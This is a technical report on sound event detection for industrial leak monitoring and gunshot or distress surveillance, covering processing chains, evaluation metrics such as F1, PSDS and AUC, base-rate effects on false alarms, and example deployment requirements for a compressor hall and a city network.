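# Sound event detection in industrial monitoring and audio surveillance: robustness risks and assurance before deployment

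## How sound event detection turns microphone signals into alarms

Sound event detection (SED) automatically identifies sounds in an audio signal and when each one starts and stops. Factories use it to detect failing machines and leaks, and security operators use it to detect breaking glass, gunshots and calls for help. The usual case for microphones over cameras, as Su, Jin and colleagues (2025) give it in *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, is that microphones cost less, have no blind spots and take no pictures of anyone. But the privacy advantage is only partial, because audio also contains conversation, as Mesaros, Heittola and colleagues (2021) point out in their tutorial *Sound Event Detection*.

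An alarm comes at the end of a series of processing steps, and each step can lose a real sound or let a false detection through.

### One recording, from microphone to alarm

Take ten seconds of audio from a shop after closing time. Somebody shouts, and a window breaks before the shout is over.

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at a fixed rate. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate in this field, a ten-second recording becomes 160,000 numbers. That rate can represent only frequencies up to 8,000 Hz.

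Few detectors work on those numbers directly. Software first cuts them into short windows and computes how much energy each window holds at each frequency. The result is a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Most systems then regroup the frequencies on the mel scale, which spaces pitches by how far apart listeners judge them to be. Mesaros and colleagues give the usual conversion:

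mel(f) = (1000 / log 2) · log(1 + f / 1000)

A tone of 1,000 Hz maps to 1,000 mel, one of 4,000 Hz to about 2,322 and one of 8,000 Hz to about 3,170. The upper half of the frequency range, from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz, therefore gets only about a quarter of the scale, which matters when the target is a high hiss from a leak. For a basic system, the tutorial recommends 40 mel bands and windows of 40 milliseconds (ms), with the energy on a logarithmic scale. Newer systems use up to 128 bands, partly because finer bands help separate overlapping sounds.

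A neural network takes this log-mel spectrogram and returns a score between 0 and 1 for every sound class in every time frame. For example, *RealDESED* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on recordings from people's homes. The full collection holds 5,710 recordings by 652 people; 3,704 of the recordings were used for training and the rest for validation and testing. The detector covers 15 household sounds and produces 25 frames a second, so ten seconds of audio yield 250 frames and 3,750 scores. Each class has its own score, and several can be high at once. This is called polyphonic detection, and it is needed in real rooms because sounds can overlap. In those recordings, two or more of the target sounds overlapped during 19% of the annotated time.

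The system then treats a class as active if its score is above a threshold. A common default is 0.5, but developers often tune it. The table shows three classes over ten frames of the shop recording, using invented scores. A 1 means active and a 0 means inactive. The rows of ones and zeros form the activity matrix, the basic output of nearly every detector in this field.

| Frame starts at (s) | 4.00 | 4.04 | 4.08 | 4.12 | 4.16 | 4.20 | 4.24 | 4.28 | 4.32 | 4.36 |
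|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shouting: score | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Shouting: above 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shouting: smoothed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Glass breaking: score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Glass breaking: above 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
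| Glass breaking: smoothed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog barking: score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dog barking: above 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog barking: smoothed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smoothing here is a median filter three frames wide, which gives each frame the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. It closes the one-frame gap in the shout and deletes the one-frame bark. Software then merges consecutive active frames into events. The output is shouting from 4.04 to 4.32 seconds and glass breaking from 4.16 to 4.36 seconds, which overlap for 160 ms.

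The last step applies a rule outside the network, such as raising an alarm for any glass event that lasts at least 100 ms outside opening hours. The event above lasts 200 ms, so it triggers the alarm. If the threshold were 0.75, the same network scores would give a glass event of only 80 ms, and the break-in would not trigger an alarm.

Smoothing involves a similar trade-off. The default median filter in *RealDESED* spans nine frames (360 ms), so it erases any isolated burst of four frames (160 ms) or less. Smoothing still improves average performance. Schmid and colleagues measured their detector with the polyphonic sound detection score (PSDS), which summarizes performance over all thresholds and, in the strict version they used, requires accurate timing. A perfect detector scores 1. Theirs scored 0.662 without smoothing, 0.693 with median filtering, and 0.731 with a newer method that finds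 the boundaries of a candidate event before comparing the whole event with the threshold. Performance varied widely between sounds. Even with the best method, the detector scored 0.968 for a vacuum cleaner and 0.442 for a light switch, and many of the sounds that matter in security work are closer in length to the light switch.

A live microphone records continuously rather than in ten-second clips, so a deployed system runs the chain on overlapping windows and combines the results. In the same tests, starting a new window every five seconds scored 0.731, compared with 0.711 for windows laid end to end, but the overlap takes more computing time.

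### Naming, timing and placing a sound

Product descriptions often don't distinguish between three tasks that share much of this processing. Tagging, or classification, names the sounds in a clip without saying when they occur. For the shop recording, a tagger would return only "shouting, glass breaking". Detection adds the start and end of each event. Localization finds where a sound came from, and it usually requires several microphones because the system compares the loudness and arrival time of the same sound at each one.

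| Task | Possible output for the shop recording | Usual input |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Shouting and glass breaking are present | One microphone |
| Detection | Glass breaking, 4.16 to 4.36 s | One microphone |
| Spatial localisation | Glass breaking, 40 degrees to the left | Several microphones |

The word "localisation" causes most of the confusion because it has two meanings. Su and colleagues, like many papers on detection, use it for finding when an event starts and ends. DCASE (2026), the yearly research challenge on the detection and classification of acoustic scenes and events, uses it for finding where a sound comes from. Older systems for this spatial task estimate a direction of arrival for each sound. The more demanding 2026 task was to use four audio channels to map the sound energy around the device and outline how far each source extends. A supplier's claim of "accurate localisation"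 can therefore refer to timing or direction, and a system can be good at one and useless at the other. From here on, temporal localisation means finding the start and end time, and spatial localisation means finding the direction or position.

### Detecting what is not normal

The methods described so far need a list of target sounds and recordings of each, which are often unavailable for machines. A bearing can fail in many ways, most of them rare, and plant managers won't repeatedly damage gearboxes to collect training data. Anomalous sound detection, the second main design, needs no list of faults because it trains a model on normal sound only. The model computes an anomaly score for each new clip, and the system flags the clip if the score exceeds a threshold.

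*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) provides a simple baseline for detecting anomalous machine sounds. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. The input is five consecutive spectrogram frames of 128 mel bands each, or 640 numbers. The network is trained only on sounds from the healthy machine, to minimise the squared difference between input and reconstruction. It reconstructs sounds unlike the training data poorly, so the average error over a clip serves as the anomaly score. The method needs little data from the customer. The challenge provides 1,000 normal clips of 6 to 16 seconds for each machine type and tests systems on machine types that were absent during development. The organisers chose this setting because a customer may own a single machine of an unfamiliar type and have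 no recordings of its faults.

An anomaly score also provides less information. It does not name the fault, and in this setup it covers a whole clip, so it does not mark a start and end either. A high score does not necessarily mean the machine is broken, because a new product on the line or a higher motor speed also changes the sound.

The choice between the two designs depends on what the operator can record in advance. Detection by class suits known sounds that are available in quantity, such as breaking glass, gunshots, screams or a smoke alarm. Anomaly detection suits a machine with a steady normal sound and unpredictable faults. It works poorly on a city street, where almost any sound can be normal. A plant that needs to detect both a failing pump and a worker calling for help has reason to run both.

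### The models behind the scores

The convolutional recurrent neural network (CRNN) was the standard detector for years and is still common where computing power is scarce. Its convolutional layers slide small filters over the spectrogram and learn local patterns, such as the sharp edge of an impact. They progressively shrink the frequency axis but leave the time axis unchanged, because the detector must track when sounds occur. Recurrent layers then carry information from frame to frame, so the model learns how long a bark or a siren usually lasts. Some also process the frames in reverse, which a live system can do only by waiting for more audio. The final layer scores each class independently. CRNNs can be very small. *Event-Grounded Question Answering over Long Audio via Structured Retrieval* (2026) describes one with about 8 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network),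 meant to run on the device.

Transformers replace the frame-to-frame relay with attention, which lets every part of the recording influence every other part directly. Most still produce frame scores, but a minority predict a set of complete events at once, an idea borrowed from object detection in images (*Towards Open World Sound Event Detection*, 2026). Transformers lead the benchmarks, though much of their lead comes from the later steps of the chain. In *Sound Event Detection with Boundary-Aware Optimization and Inference*, Schmid, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to predict starts and ends explicitly and to propose whole events, with no filter to tune afterwards. On ten mostly short sounds, including alarms, explosions, gunshots and screaming, a CRNN with 1.4 million parameters using this method scored 48.0 (PSDS on a scale of 100). That was about level with transformers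 of some 90 million parameters that used ordinary median filtering, which scored 48.2 and 48.4. On all 447 classes in AudioSet Strong, a large collection of web clips with precise time labels, their best transformer reached 49.6, up from the previous record of 46.5.

The large models owe much of their ability to pretraining. Labelling exact start and end times is slow, so AudioSet Strong has only about 100,000 training clips. Developers therefore start with an audio encoder, a network that has learned general features from far larger collections with rough labels or none, and then adjust it on the small, precisely labelled set. In *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning*, Vyas, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained one of their detectors without pretraining, and its PSDS on DESED, a benchmark of household sounds, fell from 0.39 to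 0.10. A factory with a few hundred recordings of its own therefore has good reason to start with a pretrained encoder.

All the class-based detectors above have a closed vocabulary, meaning they can report only the classes on their training list. Language-queried detectors instead take a text description, such as "metal scraping on metal", and score each frame for how well it matches. *FlexSED* (Hai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) joined a pretrained audio transformer to a text encoder to do this. On AudioSet Strong it scored 0.448, ahead of 0.399 for a fixed-list detector with the same audio backbone. On classes withheld from training, it kept 65% of its normal score when 20 were withheld and 55% when 40 were. Adding 20 labelled clips per withheld class raised those figures to 87% and 83%. An operator can therefore type in a description of a new sound and get some detection at once, but should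 collect labelled examples before relying on it.

Audio-language models answer free-form questions about a recording in text. They describe sounds well but have been poor at timing them. *SpotSound* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test in which the target fills less than a tenth of each clip on average. It scored each answer by its overlap with the true interval (the time the two share divided by the time either covers). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 25.7% and the open model Audio Flamingo 3 only 7.6%, though added time markers and dedicated training raised Audio Flamingo 3 to 57.9%. *SpotSound* also tested questions about absent sounds, which is closer to monitoring work, where the target is absent nearly all the time. On one benchmark, the open model Qwen2-Audio wrongly confirmed 57% of the absent sounds. Retraining cut this to 14%, which is still far too high for an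 alarm. In a test of 9,924 queries in *Auto-AEG* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the paper's own adapted model was the best at recovering separate events, but it recovered only 38% of the labelled intervals. The general models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The more promising approach in 2026 is to split the work between a language model and a separate detector. In *Augmenting Large Audio-Language Models with Frame-Level Grounding for Fine-Grained Temporal Perception*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) used the language model Qwen3-Omni, unchanged, only to interpret the query, and a frame-by-frame detector to time the events. Average overlap on DESED rose from 65.1% to 77.8%. Even this new design still depends on post-processing like that used for the shop recording: a median filter 15 frames wide, a threshold of 0.3, and the merging of active frames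 into events.

### Words for getting it wrong

Suppose an operator tests a glass-break detector on 10,000 one-second windows, of which 20 contain breaking glass. The detector flags 25 windows, and 16 of those contain breaking glass.

- Recall is the share of real events that the system reports: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of its reports that are real: 16 of 25, or 64%.
- The false positive rate is the share of event-free windows that it wrongly flags: 9 of 9,980, or about 0.09%.

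More than a third of the reports are false, even though the last figure sounds excellent, because glass rarely breaks. Both figures are correct for the same test. The base rate is how often the event occurs in the stream, and it largely determines how many false alarms the staff will see for each real one.

The figures also depend on what counts as a hit. Mesaros and colleagues describe two conventions. One compares the output with the human labels in coarse time segments, often one second long, as in the example. The other compares individual events and counts a detection as correct only if its start, and sometimes its end, is within a set tolerance of the label, such as 200 ms. A detector that is regularly half a second late can do well under the first convention and fail completely under the second, so a recall figure is hard to interpret unless the convention is stated.

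Domain shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained under and those it is used under. For machines, Nishida and colleagues list changes in operating speed, load, temperature, microphone placement and background noise. The recording device may also matter. The detector in *RealDESED* scored higher on recordings from iPhones and iPads than on those from Android phones, though the recordings themselves may have differed too. Recall and precision figures apply only to the conditions of the test, so a new microphone or a faster production line is a reason to measure them again.

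## Defining what the system must hear and what a mistake costs

The glass-break detector in the earlier example found 16 of 20 breakages and raised nine false reports. Whether that is good enough depends on how people respond to the reports. A shop manager who reads the list the next morning spends a few minutes on the nine false entries, but if the police have to send a patrol car for every report, they will soon stop coming.

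A deployment should therefore start with a written statement of which sounds matter, who or what acts on a report, and the consequences of each kind of mistake. Existing uses are a good guide because what follows from a report varies greatly between them.

### Industrial uses

North American freight railways place microphones beside the track to find failing wheel bearings in passing trains. A damaged bearing can give off a distinctive sound well before it overheats. The *Wayside Detector System Study* (2026), a Minnesota Department of Transportation report to the state legislature, describes two products in service. TADS needs trains to pass at 40 mph or more without braking, while RailBAM works at speeds as low as 15 mph. Railways use the detectors' reports to plan maintenance. Railinc's *Acoustic Combined Data Summary* (2025) gives the rules for the industry's shared equipment records.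 Only readings from validated detectors can open an alert on a bearing, and five clean readings in a row close the record. The railways rely on heat sensors for emergencies because a bearing at a critical temperature can fail in as little as three minutes.

Mistakes have more serious consequences in gas leak detection. Gas escaping from a pipe at more than about 2 bar produces ultrasound, which a detector can pick up without the gas having to reach a sensor. *Acoustic leak detection*, guidance for inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that such detectors are in use on North Sea platforms. Some operators have connected them to the emergency shutdown system, so a detection can stop production without anyone's approval. The simplest detectors compare the loudness of the ultrasound with a set level, but detectors that use neural networks have been sold for over a decade.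 *Ultrasonic Gas Detectors With Artificial Neural Network Intelligence Improve Process Safety* (Olesen, 2014) describes one from Gassonic, which trains the network at the factory on recordings of leaks and industrial noise.

The documented practice for pumps and valves is routine maintenance with hand-held ultrasonic detectors, which HSE recommends because they are very effective at finding small leaks, including leaks from gland packing, the seal around a valve stem or pump shaft. A technician finds the leak and somebody repairs it. The DCASE challenge described earlier tests detectors that look for anomalies in the running sound of a whole machine, but their output is a score that nobody acts on. Research detectors also recognise alarm sounders, which could let a plant monitor an old control panel that has no data connection, but those tests also produce only a score.

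Acoustic cameras combine a microphone array with a picture, so the user can see where a sound comes from. The trade magazine Engineer Live notes that maintenance teams often use them to find compressed-air leaks. The cameras also reveal partial discharges, which are small electrical discharges that bridge only part of the insulation on high-voltage equipment. NL Acoustics, which makes such cameras, reports that an international energy company uses them on power lines, cable terminations and 20 kV disconnectors. The advice is to recheck a mild discharge from time to time, and to inspect a severe one immediately and possibly replace the part.

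### Surveillance uses

City gunshot detection networks are the best-known audio surveillance product in use. *Gunshot Detection*, a guide by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group critical of the technology), explains how they work. Sensors on lamp posts and buildings pick up a loud noise, software compares it with the acoustic signature of a gunshot, and differences in arrival time between sensors give the location. At ShotSpotter, the largest vendor, people listen to the sound before the company alerts the police, who drive to the location expecting gunfire.

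Other products cover more kinds of sound. ITEA's *Detecting Public safety risks using sound cameras* (2020) is a European software research programme's description of sound cameras made by the Dutch company Sorama. The cameras' alarms can alert the police, and each alarm includes a short recording from before and after it.

Indoor detectors also detect screams and breaking glass. In *Accelerating Emergency Response in Airport Environments*, Smažinka, Ščurek and Hrinko (2025) tested a commercial model during a police exercise in an administrative building at Prague airport. Officers played the attackers in four scenarios, and the researchers compared the detector's first alert with the first report by other means.

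| Scenario | Detector's first alert | First report by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Man harasses a receptionist quietly | None until security arrived | 88 s, panic button |
| Former employee shouts at a receptionist | 5 s | 30 s, call to security |
| Two gunmen attack the reception desk | 5 s | 410 s, emergency call |
| Two gunmen attack a training room | 5 s | 87 s, emergency call |

The average alert time of 5 seconds for the detectors, against about 176 for phone calls, leaves out the quiet scenario, in which only the panic button worked. Much of the difference comes from one attack that nobody phoned in for almost seven minutes. The paper reports the difference as statistically significant (p < 0.01), but its three gaps of 25, 405 and 82 seconds give a t statistic of about 1.4, far short of significance. It is still plausible that detectors are faster in loud incidents, because they don't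 need a frightened person to find a phone. The exercise produced no false alarms, but that is little evidence of how often they would occur in a busy terminal, as Smažinka and colleagues caution. The detectors stood on tripods and were not connected to the airport's live security system. None of the reported detections was of breaking glass.

SINTRA is a European project on protecting infrastructure, and the harbour systems in its *Adversarial attack prevention and mitigation report* (2026) are research prototypes. Most of the detectors it lists use video or radar, but three sites have audio. Autoencoders monitor sound at a truck park and at the Rode Vaart maritime site. At the Port of Kemi, outdoor microphones supplement cameras and vibration sensors along a fence. Staff must approve any alarm, gate closure or dispatch.

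The project also has a test site in the Dutch port of Moerdijk. Heper's *Data Capturing Event in Port of Moerdijk* (2024) describes a day the team spent there acting out crimes in front of three acoustic arrays and several cameras. According to ITEA's *SINTRA field lab develops next-generation security solutions in the Port of Moerdijk* (2025), combining sensor types raised the detection score for simple offences such as vandalism from 88 to 92, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. ITEA gives no separate figure for sound. Round-the-clock tests against real crime were still to come, and the project runs until August 2027.

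The detector for homes trained on the *RealDESED* recordings is also a research system. It marks sounds in stored clips, and nobody responds to what it detects.

### Four roles for a detector

In order of increasing authority, a detector can log events for later review, advise an operator, raise an alarm that sends people to respond, or shut something down automatically.

Suppose a detector misses one real event in ten and wrongly flags one ten-second window in 100,000. A year contains about 3.15 million such windows, so the detector produces about 32 false reports a year, whatever it is used for.

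| Role | Existing example | Cost of 32 false reports a year | Cost of missing one event in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Railway bearing records | A few hours of reading | Small if the bearing soon passes another detector |
| Advice | Harbour control room | One needless check every 11 days | Moderate while cameras and patrols continue |
| Alarm that sends people | City gunshot network | 32 armed responses to nothing | A victim depends on someone phoning |
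| Automatic shutdown | Offshore leak detection | 32 production stops, and pressure to disconnect the detector | Gas keeps escaping until something else detects it |

How much a miss matters depends heavily on whether the system gets another chance to detect the event. A gunshot is over in a fraction of a second, so there may be no other chance. A faulty bearing can be checked repeatedly. If misses were independent, three checks would cut the chance of missing the fault from 10% to 0.1%, but a quiet fault may be missed every time. A gas leak also lasts longer than a gunshot, but a leak too faint to detect in one window is usually too faint in the next.

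Even a system that only keeps a log can have high stakes. If a plant cancels its monthly inspections because the log looks clean, the log becomes the only safeguard. Requiring human approval also adds little protection if the operator can't check the report. An operator with a camera view can reject a false report, but one who sees only a red light will either obey it every time or learn to ignore it. Railways try to prevent this "notification fatigue", as MnDOT calls it, by announcing to train crews only readings above a set threshold. They also grade alerts, from a note that a part has begun to degrade to an order to pull the car from service, so the same detector can fill several roles.

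Voting is another way to separate roles. HSE advises operators to consider two leak detectors at one location, depending on how critical the resulting action is. Either detector could then raise the alarm, while a shutdown would require both to detect a leak. If their errors were independent, two detectors with the error rates above would cause a false shutdown about once in 3,000 years. But they would also fail to trigger a shutdown in 19% of real leaks, up from 10% with one detector. In practice, both microphones pick up the same venting relief valve, so false shutdowns would be much more common than calculated.

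### A compressor hall and a city

Two invented sites will serve as examples from here on.

The compressor hall at the onshore gas plant is 40 metres long and 20 metres wide. It is well ventilated and holds four compressors handling natural gas at about 40 bar. Ultrasonic leak detectors that use a neural network hang in pairs above the machines. If one detector reports a leak, the hall is evacuated and the control room is alerted. If both detectors in a pair report a leak, the gas supply is also shut off. The plant keeps its conventional gas detectors because an ultrasonic detector cannot measure gas that has already collected.

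The city network covers 10 square kilometres. Software flags possible gunshots, and a reviewer listens to each one. If the reviewer confirms a gunshot, police go to the location marked on a map.

The sounds a system must detect determine some of its hardware. CENELEC's *Fixed Ultrasonic Gas Leak Detectors (UGLD)* (2023), the European standard EN 50724, sets the calibration band for leak detectors at 16 to 64 kHz. Covering that band requires at least 128,000 measurements a second, and the rate used for the shop recording would capture none of it.

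In the table below, a false report is one made when nothing dangerous happened. A wrong class means the system detected a real danger but labelled it as something harmless.

| Error | Gas leak in the compressor hall | Gunfire in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | Gas collects around people and running machinery, and may ignite | A wounded person waits for a passer-by to call |
| False | Needless evacuation or shutdown; staff lose trust and turn the sensitivity down | Police expecting a gunman meet people setting off fireworks |
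| Late | More gas escapes before the supply closes | The victim loses more blood; the shooter and witnesses leave |
| Wrong class | The leak goes down as escaping compressed air and waits for the next maintenance round | The shots go down as fireworks and nobody comes |
| Wrong place | A crew isolates the wrong compressor or walks into the gas | Police search the wrong street and may stop people with no connection to the shooting |

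Missing an event and misclassifying it can cause the same harm, but they need different fixes. Adding sensors may help when a sound never reached a microphone, but it won't stop a reviewer from mistaking gunfire for fireworks.

HSE's *Leak / gas detection* also includes detectors that break down while still reading zero. On the operator's screen, a failed microphone looks the same as a quiet hall, so CENELEC requires a fault signal when an ultrasonic sensor fails. At least one product tests its microphone every 15 minutes, according to Process Industry Informer's *Gassonic Observer-H Ultrasonic Gas Leak Detector Receives Bureau Veritas NR467*. Both example sites should require sensor failures to be reported within that time.

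### Turning hazards into requirements

A requirement protects people only if a test can show that the system fails to meet it. "The system shall detect leaks reliably" is too vague for that, so the requirements below use specific numbers. These numbers are illustrative, and a real site would set its own.

| Error | Compressor hall | City network |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | Report at least 95% of 25 g/s leaks anywhere in the hall, with all compressors running | Report at least 90% of outdoor gunfire incidents inside the boundary |
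| False | At most one false evacuation a quarter and one false shutdown in two years, for the whole hall | At most one dispatch in ten to a place without gunfire |
| Late | Alarm within 15 s of the start of the leak, shutdown command within 30 s | Alert to the dispatcher within 60 s of the first shot in 95% of reported incidents, including human review |
| Wrong class | No harmless label on any of 60 staged leaks | Harmless label on at most 2% of confirmed gunfire incidents |
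| Wrong place | Correct compressor for 95% of reported leaks | Reported point within 25 m of the shooter in 90% of reported incidents |

The leak size comes from CENELEC, whose reference leak releases 25 grams a second through a 2 mm nozzle at about 38 bar. Neither a recall figure for leaks nor a supplier's detection range can be interpreted without a leak size and pressure. HSE gives a detection radius of up to 10 metres. Process Industry Informer gives 20 metres for leaks down to 100 grams a second, four times the reference leak, and Olesen gives 28 metres without stating a leak size. A radius of 28 metres covers nearly eight times the floor area of a 10-metre one, so a plant that accepts the larger figure without checking it could buy far too few detectors.

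The 95% target reflects what the ultrasonic detectors add. Based on actual offshore releases, HSE puts the detection efficiency of conventional gas detectors at 65%, which leaves 35 leaks in 100 undetected. If the ultrasonic detectors caught 95% of those, fewer than two of the original 100 would remain undetected. This again assumes that the two types of detector miss leaks independently, which is more reasonable here than for two identical microphones because ventilation that carries gas away from a conventional sensor doesn't silence the leak.

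Almost all of the delay in the hall is deliberate. Process Online's *Ultrasonic gas leak detection* calculates the total delay as the alarm delay set on the instrument, commonly 10 to 30 seconds, plus the time the sound takes to arrive, which is about 0.03 seconds over 10 metres. Operators set the alarm delay because short bursts of ultrasound usually come from valves and other harmless sources. In 30 seconds the reference leak would release 750 grams of natural gas, enough to bring roughly 22 cubic metres of air to the lowest concentration that can explode (about 5% for methane). A leak of 100 grams a second would affect four times that volume in the same time.

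The 60-second limit for the city is based on how quickly people report shots themselves. In the Prague exercise, they took between 30 seconds and nearly seven minutes to raise the alarm. A network slower than most callers adds only a location and possibly reports of shots that nobody phones in.

The requirements can also conflict. An ultrasonic detector cannot identify which gas is leaking, and CENELEC's tests use compressed air or nitrogen as a substitute. The plant must therefore treat every leak sound in the hall as natural gas until someone has checked, so a split air hose will cause a false evacuation. The plant can meet both requirements only by keeping its air lines in good repair. It should not sort leaks by loudness because, as HSE notes, the relation between sound level and flammable hazard is poorly understood.

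A stricter error limit takes more tests to prove. If the system labels 60 staged leaks without an error, we can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 leaks, again without an error. The tests also have to cover the whole site, since there can be gaps between sensors even when each one works well. HSE's *Fixed flammable gas detector systems on offshore installations* acknowledges that the performance of a whole detector network is difficult to assess, which is a good reason to stage leaks at many points in the hall.

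### From gunshots to human distress

A new purpose can invalidate this work even if the hardware stays the same. In *Flock's Gunshot Detection Microphones Will Start Listening for Human Voices*, Guariglia (2025) reported in October that Flock Safety was rolling out audio detection of "human distress". Flock, an American police-technology company best known for its licence-plate readers, already sold microphones for detecting gunshots.

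If the example city accepted such an update, its requirement for missed events would no longer fit, because screams are much quieter than gunshots. Sound in the open loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a scream 40 decibels quieter than a shot falls to the same level at a hundredth of the distance. Sensors that pick up a shot from a kilometre away would pick up that scream from only 10 metres, leaving most of the city without coverage for screams. A scream that did reach a sensor would often reach only one, so the network could not locate it by comparing arrival times.

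False reports would be harder to define for shrieks than for gunfire, which often leaves casings, bullet holes or a victim. A shriek may come from an assault, a football match or children playing, and officers who find an empty pavement may never know which. The city cannot calculate how many dispatches were justified without a way to establish what happened. Many emergencies would also make no sound the system could use, as in the Prague scenario where a man quietly harassed a receptionist.

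The response also needs rethinking, because a person in distress may need an ambulance or a mental-health worker, and an armed patrol could make things worse. The system would also be listening for voices deliberately, which privacy law may treat more strictly than recording them by accident. EFF reports that police have already used voices recorded by gunshot detectors as evidence in court.

The city should therefore treat distress detection as a new system with its own hazard table and tests. Until the test results are available, the new function should not dispatch anyone and should log only times and scores, not speech.

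## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

The detector in the compressor hall must report 95% of leaks and cause no more than one false evacuation a quarter. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more leaks but also causes more false alarms. Ideally, a supplier would state the recall at the threshold the site will use. Suppliers and researchers more often give a summary score, and the common scores leave out much of what an alarm operator needs.

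### What the benchmark scores leave out

F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The glass-break detector has 64% precision and 80% recall, which gives an F1 of 71%. A detector with those two figures swapped would have the same F1 but miss 36% of breakages instead of 20%. F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, which suits neither the compressor hall nor the city.

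F1 also changes with the threshold. Ebbers, Haeb-Umbach and Serizel (2022), in *Threshold Independent Evaluation of Sound Event Detection Scores*, raised one detector's F1 from 51.8% to 57.2% by tuning the threshold for each class, without changing the network. *Fine-Grained Engine Fault Sound Event Detection Using Multimodal Signals* (2024) reports each fault's F1 at the threshold that maximized it. A plant that needs a stricter threshold to limit false alarms will probably get a lower F1.

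With segment-based F1 and the usual one-second segments, a ten-second siren counts about ten times as much as a gunshot, and three shots within one segment count as one.

Event-based F1 depends on the tolerance allowed around each event's boundaries, called a collar. The usual collar is 200 ms at the start of an event and, at the end, 200 ms or 20% of the event's length, whichever is longer. Suppose a window breaks at 4.16 seconds and the detector reports it at 4.46 seconds, 300 ms late. Because the reported start is outside the collar, the report counts as a false alarm and the break counts as a miss, even though a guard would never notice the delay. The engine-fault paper used a 500 ms collar, which would allow this start time.

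Collars also penalise reasonable differences in labelling. If an annotator marks a series of barks as one event and the detector reports each bark, the result is several false alarms and a miss. Bilen, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for the Robust Evaluation of Sound Event Detection*, proposed scoring by overlap instead. A report is false if too little of it overlaps real events of its class, and a real event counts as found if valid reports cover enough of it. They rescored three detectors from that year's DCASE challenge:

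| F1 under each scoring rule | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collars | 23.7% | 42.3% | 39.9% |
| At least 50% overlap | 61.4% | 60.1% | 63.2% |
| At least 80% overlap | 37.0% | 39.5% | 43.6% |

Detector 2 ranked first under collars and last under the 50% rule. However, a late report can still fail an overlap rule. For example, a 200 ms glass break reported 300 ms late has no overlap with the real event.

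The polyphonic sound detection score (PSDS) also uses overlap. It plots recall against the number of false positives per hour as the threshold varies, then takes the area under the curve:

PSDS = (1 / e_max) × area under r(e) from e = 0 to e = e_max

Here e is the number of false positives per hour, and r(e) is the average recall across classes at that rate. Many versions subtract a penalty for uneven performance between classes. The usual limit, e_max, is 100 false positives per hour, or 2,400 a day, for each class. A site that can tolerate one a day operates in the first 0.04% of that range, which contributes almost nothing to the score. Lowering the limit can also change how detectors rank. In tests by Bilen and colleagues, detector 3 scored higher than detector 1 with the limit at 100 (0.493 against 0.486) but lower with the limit at 50 (0.372 against 0.398).

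Two PSDS figures with the same label may not be comparable. The DCASE challenge on household sounds required 70% overlap for "PSDS1", while the engine-fault paper required only 5%. The score also depends on how the software calculates it. Ebbers and colleagues got 0.358 for one detector with 50 evenly spaced thresholds and 0.400 with an exact calculation.

Tests of anomalous sound detection usually report AUC, the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous clip scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50%. The 2026 DCASE baseline scored between 38% and 69% under changed conditions, depending on the machine. AUC covers every false positive rate up to 100%, while partial AUC covers only the low end, which Nishida and colleagues set at 0 to 10%. But with ten-second windows, even a 10% rate means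 864 false alarms a day. Their development data has 100 normal test clips per machine, so the lowest nonzero rate you can measure with it is 1%, or 86 false alarms a day.

### From a false positive rate to alarms per day

None of these scores takes account of how rare the event is at a particular site. Suppose a detector examines N windows, and a share b of them, the base rate, contain the event. With recall R, it correctly flags R × b × N windows. With false positive rate f, it wrongly flags f × (1 − b) × N. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

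precision = R × b / (R × b + f × (1 − b))

For the glass-break test, b was 0.002, R was 0.8 and f was about 0.0009, which gives the 64% found earlier.

A sensor might monitor a machine that develops one audible fault in 100 days. Ten-second windows give 8,640 decisions a day, so a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 8.6 false alarms a day, or 864 in 100 days. If the fault fills one window, b is 1 in 864,000. With 95% recall, the detector raises an average of 0.95 real alarms over the same period, so about one alarm in 900 is real.

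The same detector would have a precision of 99.9% and an F1 of 97% in a test where half the audio windows contained faults. Test sets over-represent rare events because measuring recall takes many examples, as Bilen and colleagues point out for breaking glass. Recall and the false positive rate can carry over to a site with similar sounds, but precision and F1 can do so only if the base rate is also the same.

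Better recall would hardly help, because even if the detector caught every fault, only one alarm in 865 would be real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would make about one alarm in 92 real.

With 100 sensors, the result depends on whether the number of faults grows too:

| | One sensor | 100 sensors on 100 such machines | 100 sensors, one fault on the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
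| False alarms a day | 8.6 | 864 | 864 |
| Real faults in 100 days | 1 | 100 | 1 |
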